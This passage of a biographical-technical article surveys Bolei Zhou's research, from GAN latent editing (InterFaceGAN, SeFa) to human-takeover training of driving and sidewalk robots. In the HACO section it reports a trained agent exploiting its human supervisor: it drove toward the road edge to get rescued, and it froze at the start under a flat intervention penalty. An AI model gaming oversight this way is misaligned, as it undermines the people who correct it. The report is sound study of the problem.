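A latent-space boundary can exist for a concept that the generator does not control. Yang and colleagues, working on scenes, therefore tested each concept by moving many latent vectors along the normal to its boundary and measuring how much a classifier's score for the concept rose. They averaged the changes, counting every decrease as zero. Random fluctuations alone would make this average positive, so it is better for ranking concepts than for proving that the generator controls any one of them.

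StyleGAN feeds its latent vector into every layer, so the researchers could change the vector at some layers but not others. Changes at the early layers mostly altered the layout of a generated room. The middle layers controlled the objects, and changing them could turn a bedroom into a living room. The later layers controlled lighting and colour.

### SeFa: directions without labels

These methods could find only attributes that already had a classifier. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) removed that requirement with SeFa, short for "semantic factorization". SeFa uses only the generator's weights and takes less than a second per model. Shen and Zhou presented it at a conference in 2021.

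The first step of many generators multiplies the latent vector by a matrix of learned weights, A, and adds a constant vector, b:

y = Az + b

If the latent vector moves by αn, the result moves by αAn, whatever the starting image. A direction n has no effect if An is zero and a large effect if An is long. SeFa looks for the directions of length one that maximise ‖An‖², the squared length of An. If A triples lengths along one axis and leaves those along another unchanged, SeFa ranks the first axis higher. In general, the best directions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which standard software can calculate directly. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that this is roughly principal component analysis, a common way to find the main directions of variation, applied to the weights.

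A person must still look at the resulting images to name each direction. SeFa found directions for hair colour and brightness, and for hairstyles, which are too varied for a yes-or-no label. It also worked on cats, cars and anime faces. People preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time over those of GANSpace, which finds directions from a large sample of latent vectors.

SeFa's search for large changes can pick out ones that are not meaningful and miss meaningful ones that are small. It found no separate direction for eyeglasses. The closest was its gender direction, which raised the glasses score by only 0.09 and the male score by 0.55. In *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, Zhou (2021) concluded that methods with labels gave the best edits where labels were available. He listed accurate inversion of real photographs and precise local editing among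 the remaining problems.

### After diffusion models

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, have since replaced GANs in much of image generation. *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026) places InterFaceGAN in a stage of image editing before diffusion-based editors, which often take written instructions. The older methods do not transfer easily to diffusion models, whose latent spaces, according to *LatentGandr* (2026), are generally harder to interpret and lack clear directions for attributes such as age.

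Researchers have nevertheless kept some of the ideas. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) builds on SeFa and extracts editing directions from the weights of the diffusion model layers that relate different parts of an image to one another. Researchers also still develop GANs, and *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports that GANSpace still works on a new GAN design.

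*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses InterFaceGAN to edit faces and show which features matter to a classifier. In that study, a non-linear classifier for youth still seemed to confuse older age with masculinity. Shen and colleagues had hoped that non-linear methods would improve large edits, but this result suggests that non-linear methods alone will not remove correlations between attributes.

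### Students, teaching and public statements

Shen led both InterFaceGAN and SeFa and completed his doctorate in 2020. Ceyuan Yang, who co-led the scene study with Shen, finished in 2022. Yinghao Xu, another doctoral student, shared first authorship with Shen on a 2021 paper about using the features that generators learn for other tasks. Xiaoou Tang, Zhou's former M.Phil. adviser, co-authored InterFaceGAN.

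Zhou's CV also lists a graduate seminar on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using a reward signal. He taught the seminar in spring 2019 and spring 2020, then a full graduate course in autumn 2020. By then his group had begun research on driving. From January 2020, he helped develop an AI curriculum for Hong Kong's secondary schools, writing material for the computer vision section. CUHK's engineering and education faculties ran the project jointly, with funding from the Hong Kong Jockey Club.

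In December 2019, CUHK (2019) announced that MIT Technology Review had named Zhou one of the 20 people on its 2020 Innovators Under 35 list for the Asia-Pacific region. The announcement cited his work on making AI models more understandable. Zhou said he was confident that his group would keep leading the development of "interpretable, robust, and safe AI technologies". His statement described a goal more than the generator studies, which tested control over images rather than safety.

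The following April, in CUHK's *Into the Black Box* (2020), Zhou said that one direction for the field was "to make computers more interpretable to begin with". GAN Dissection, InterFaceGAN and SeFa, by contrast, all examine generators that are already trained. He was also working with mechanical engineers to make robots more reliable, and hoped to extend his interpretability work to healthcare.

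## Robots, human control and the present group at UCLA (2022–2026)

Zhou joined UCLA as an assistant professor of computer science in January 2022. UCLA Samueli (2021), the university's engineering school, announced that he planned to develop AI systems that explain their decisions and account for fairness and bias. He is now an associate professor and holds an adjunct post in computational medicine. Since the move, his group, the Vision and Autonomy Intelligence Lab, has done much of its work on machines that drive or walk, and on how people can correct them. The group's publication list includes no paper since 2022 with fairness or bias in its title.

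### Steering an agent through its units

A robot or simulated car acts on a policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into actions. If the policy is a neural network, its units can be matched to movements, much as Network Dissection matched units to visual concepts. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) took this idea from neuroscience, where electrically stimulating particular areas of a primate's motor cortex produces particular movements.

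They let a trained agent run for a few episodes and recorded the output of every unit, along with measures of motion such as speed and turning rate. A unit and the movement it drives may be out of step, which makes the raw curves hard to compare. The program therefore cuts each recording into short overlapping windows and calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each window. The result is a spectrogram, SG. For a unit z and a movement s, the mismatch is

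Dis(z, s) = ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖₂

The unit with the lowest average mismatch becomes the "motor primitive" for that movement.

The spectrogram does not show whether the unit's output and the movement rise together or in opposition. For that, the program finds p, the average phase difference at the movement's main frequency, and computes

ρ = 1 − |2p|/π

This gives 1 when the two are in step and −1 when they are half a cycle apart. To produce the movement, a person presses a key and the program replaces the unit's output with cρ, where c is a strength the researchers usually found by trial and error. The policy needs no retraining. Some behaviours require several units. For example, Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot trained only to move forward, did a backflip using the units for height, pitch and knee force.

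The matching rule picks a unit for every movement, however poor the match, whereas Network Dissection leaves a unit unlabelled if its overlap is too low. Activating the units therefore gives better evidence. Li and colleagues trained a driving policy on simulated roads with light traffic, then tested it on 20 unseen maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people took part.

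| Who controlled the car | Success rate | Collisions per drive | Steps of human input per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | None |
| Policy, with a person driving during takeovers | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Policy, with a person activating units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The person made the judgements, and activating units let them act on those judgements with little effort. With a policy trained using a second algorithm, activating units saved about as much effort but was no longer safer. It led to 0.80 collisions per drive, compared with 0.42 when the person drove during takeovers.

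In another test, a simulated four-legged robot that could not sense obstacles had to cross ground scattered with trees. It covered 6.6 metres alone and 16.9 metres with a person activating its units. A robot with vision, trained for that task, covered 18.6 metres. Li and colleagues applied Policy Dissection only to policies that took lists of measurements as input, not images, and warned that the method gives no theoretical guarantee of safety.

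### Training on takeovers

Policy Dissection helps an agent while it is working, but the agent doesn't learn from the help. Zhou's group had already begun to train agents on human corrections, because trial and error is dangerous on a road and it is hard to write a reward that covers overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and everything else a driver should do.

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), Zhenghao Peng, Quanyi Li and colleagues used a trained driving program as the guardian that stepped in. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Li, Peng and Zhou replaced the program with a person at a steering wheel. In their method, HACO, the person takes over whenever the simulated car seems about to do something dangerous. Training then raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the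 agent had proposed, with no other reward.

The agent also pays a cost for causing a takeover. If a_n is the agent's action and a_h the person's, each a list of control values, the cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The penalty is zero if the agent's and the human's actions point the same way and two if they are opposite. HACO applies it only at the first step of a takeover. People react late, so the agent may already be correcting itself when they step in. In that case, the formula keeps the penalty small.

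Both details mattered. Without a penalty for interventions, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, because being rescued raised its estimated values. With a flat penalty of one per intervention, it learned to stay at the starting point. Both versions had a success rate of zero when tested alone. Each ran only once, but the results are clear examples of an agent exploiting its supervisor and of a penalty that overcorrects.

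The full HACO method reached 83% success on unseen roads after 30,000 steps, about 50 minutes, with the person driving for some 8,300 of them. Training involved about 30 safety violations. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method needed a million steps to reach 82% and had about 2,760 violations. In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO succeeded only 35% of the time, though it matched a standard method that used over 60 times as much data. The agents also drove too cautiously, probably because human supervisors tend to slow the car down when they take over.

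### Predictive Preference Learning

HACO and its successors, including a 2023 method called PVP, left the supervisor to guess where the agent was heading. Many such methods also corrected the agent only in the situation where the person stepped in, so it could repeat the mistake a moment later. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, addressed both problems with a short forecast. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

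1. The agent proposes an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. A predictor calculates the path over the next ten steps, one second of driving, if the agent keeps repeating that action.
2. The screen shows the path as a row of dots. If it leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over for the next ten steps. Otherwise the agent continues.
3. At each step of a takeover, the program stores the current state and the person's action as an example to copy.
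4. It also samples the action the agent would have taken and predicts the next L states under it. For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a preference for the person's action over the agent's.
5. The policy trains on the examples and the preferences together.

If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the quantity to minimise is

−E[log π(a_h | s)] − E[log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃))]

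The first average runs over the stored examples and the second over the stored preferences, whose states are written s̃. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β is set to 0.1. The second term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the policy is twice as likely to choose the agent's action as the person's, the term is 0.728. If it is twice as likely to choose the person's action, the term falls to 0.659, so training moves the policy towards the person's choice.

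The weak point is step 4, which assumes that the person would do the same thing in every predicted state. A driver who swerves left around an obstacle may need to steer right soon afterwards. Cai and colleagues proved that, for small β, the gap in expected reward between the person's policy and the agent's is of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how imperfectly the agent has learned the stored preferences. δ_pref measures how much those preferences differ from what the person and agent would really do in those states, and δ_dist measures how much the stored states differ from the ones the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving tests, the best L was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

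Five students with driving licences supervised the agent in one set of tests, and a trained program supervised it in place of a person in the others. The table compares PPL with PVP.

| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's own success | PPL success | Steps supervised / total, PPL | PVP success | Steps supervised / total, PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | People | 95% | 76% | 2,900 / 10,000 | 46% | 4,900 / 10,000 |
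| Driving | Program | 83% | 80% | 1,200 / 6,000 | 56% | 2,500 / 10,000 |
| Wiping a board | Program | 84% | 80% | 200 / 2,000 | 58% | 2,300 / 4,000 |
| Fitting a ring on a peg | Program | 60% | 51% | 48,000 / 200,000 | 35% | 49,000 / 200,000 |

PPL came close to the simulated supervisors but stayed 19 points below the human ones. The test with people was small, covered only driving and took 12 minutes per run, but it is more informative because simulated supervisors intervene by a fixed rule and never get tired.

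Both parts of the training were necessary. With a simulated supervisor and 10,000 steps, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for preferences alone. Replacing the simulator's own forecasts with a crude predictor that assumed all other traffic was standing still lowered the success rate only to 78%, which is encouraging for real vehicles. But every PPL experiment was in simulation, and the method assumes that the supervisor always knows the right action.

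### From simulated roads to simulated sidewalks

The driving tests used MetaDrive, a simulator the group built in 2021. It generates road maps automatically, so researchers can train an agent on one set of maps and test it on others. It is also light enough to run in real time while a person drives.

The group then moved to sidewalks with MetaUrban and Urban-Sim, both presented in 2025. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, in which a program joins standard blocks such as straight stretches, curves and intersections into a street network. The program divides each block into zones, including road, curb and sidewalk, and places objects in them at random.

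Automatic layouts can miss the clutter of real streets. For *UrbanVerse* (2025), Mingxuan Liu, Honglin He and colleagues built interactive scenes from city-tour videos, using a large library of digital objects. Poor light, fast camera movement or blocked views can cause the system to misplace objects, and it does not yet cover parks or campuses.

SidewalkBench uses these tools to compare nine camera-based navigation models on a simulated four-wheeled delivery robot. Its longest tests cover 36.5 kilometres of routes. The robot fails when it collides with something, leaves the permitted path or gets stuck, and the program then puts it back on its route. The best model was openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which the researchers had retrained on 1,000 hours of sidewalk data. It failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, so a typical two-kilometre delivery would need 13.6 human takeovers.

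The researchers also retrained openpilot and an older model, ViNT, on different amounts of data.

| Model | Training data | Failures per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| ViNT | General navigation data | 25.24 |
| ViNT | 300 hours on sidewalks | 1.24 |
| openpilot | 10 hours on sidewalks | 7.57 |
| openpilot | 100 hours on sidewalks | 2.59 |
| openpilot | 300 hours on sidewalks | 1.80 |
| openpilot | 1,000 hours on sidewalks | 0.68 |

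Liu and colleagues concluded that the amount and kind of data matter far more than the design of the network. The table mostly supports this, but with the same 300 hours of data, ViNT failed about a third less often than openpilot over long distances, so design has some effect there.

Dealing with people was the hardest part of the tests. Openpilot got past a person standing in its way in 83% of trials, but in only 16% when someone walked straight at it and in none when pedestrians shared a crosswalk with it. When a pedestrian held up a hand to stop the robot, the nine models stopped properly in an average of 1.7% of trials. This is a serious gap for machines meant to stay under human control, because a bystander has no remote control and can only gesture.

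Extra training in the simulator improved FlowPilot, one of the group's own models. On the stop gesture, it went from 0% to 49% in simulation and from 0% to 50% in a small real-world test. On crosswalks, it rose from 14% to 69% in simulation and from 0% to 40% in the real world. However, the simulated pedestrians follow fixed rules, and unlike on a real street, everything pauses while a model computes its next move.

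### Coco Robotics

Two of SidewalkBench's authors work at Coco Robotics, a sidewalk delivery company, and Zhou listed both Coco and UCLA as his affiliations on the paper. Coco appointed him chief AI scientist in October 2025. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in MarTech Series' *Renowned AI Researcher Bolei Zhou Joins Coco Robotics*, he would lead a new Physical AI Lab, for AI that controls machines in the physical world, and use data from thousands of robots and millions of miles of deliveries. The size of the fleet is uncertain, because Coco said in an undated press release for a later robot that it was "on track" to reach thousands of robots by the end of the year.

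In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Zhou (2025) set out a three-part plan. The first part is to train a general navigation model on video from Coco's robots, much as language models learn from text. Zhou argued that a robot cannot learn from video alone what would have happened had it acted differently, so the second part is reinforcement learning in simulated streets, some of them reconstructed from Coco's footage. The third is to learn from the remote operators who watch the robots and step in when one is unsure. Each intervention would become training data, and the robots would gradually learn to anticipate what the operator wants.

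The SidewalkBench results favour the first part, since more sidewalk data kept reducing failures, and give the second some early support. The evidence for the third comes from PPL and from an earlier method that the group adapted for mobile robots. PPL's supervisors watched one simulated vehicle closely for minutes at a time. Zhou's plan would depend on operators intervening in live deliveries, where they may be slower or less consistent. He gave no results from Coco's fleet.

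### The lab and its funding

The Vision and Autonomy Intelligence Lab's robots now include a Coco delivery robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, a Booster T1 humanoid and a robotic chair. Its former doctoral students include Peng, who worked on most of the takeover methods and went to Amazon's robotics group in 2026, and Yinghao Xu, an incoming assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yujun Shen, who led InterFaceGAN, is at Alibaba.

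Five of the lab's papers, including SidewalkBench and FlowPilot, were on the programme of the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning. Newer work includes ChairNav, on wheelchairs that navigate long distances and adapt to their users. The lab still works on image generation. Vista4D, also from 2026, regenerates an existing video from new camera positions.

In 2023, Zhou received Intel's Rising Star Faculty Award, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded a three-year, $960,000 grant for MetaDriverse, an open simulation platform for driving research. In February 2024, he won an NSF CAREER award. According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Professor Receives NSF CAREER Award*, it provides $587,000 over five years to bring human interaction into the training of AI that acts in the physical world.

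In January 2025 Zhou was one of 24 people to receive a Young Investigator award from the US Office of Naval Research, worth up to $750,000 over three years, for work on simulation and on models that combine vision and language. On 23 October 2026 the Vision and Autonomy Intelligence Lab announced a research grant from the Okawa Foundation.

### Safety, trust and alignment

Zhou makes his fullest public case for human oversight in the summary of another NSF project, *Efficient Human-in-the-loop Learning for Human-centric Cyber-Physical Systems*, which runs from October 2024 to September 2027. The project covers assistive driving and exoskeletons, the powered frames that help people move. Zhou describes machines that "augment human capabilities instead of replacing humans". A person watches over the machine during training, intervenes when it does something unsafe and demonstrates the right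 action. Zhou expects this to improve safety and "AI alignment", which here means that the machine does what its user wants. His profile at UCLA Computational Medicine gives his aim as "interpretable and trustworthy human-AI interaction".

His role at Coco is harder to reconcile with the first of these statements. He described the company's mission as making robots as reliable and intelligent "as human couriers and beyond", and the SidewalkBench paper lists lower labour costs among the benefits of autonomy. Unlike an exoskeleton, which has to work with its wearer, a delivery robot that learns well from its operators will need them less and less. In both the NSF summary and the Coco plan, Zhou discusses supervising particular machines but not AI governance or the risks of more general systems.
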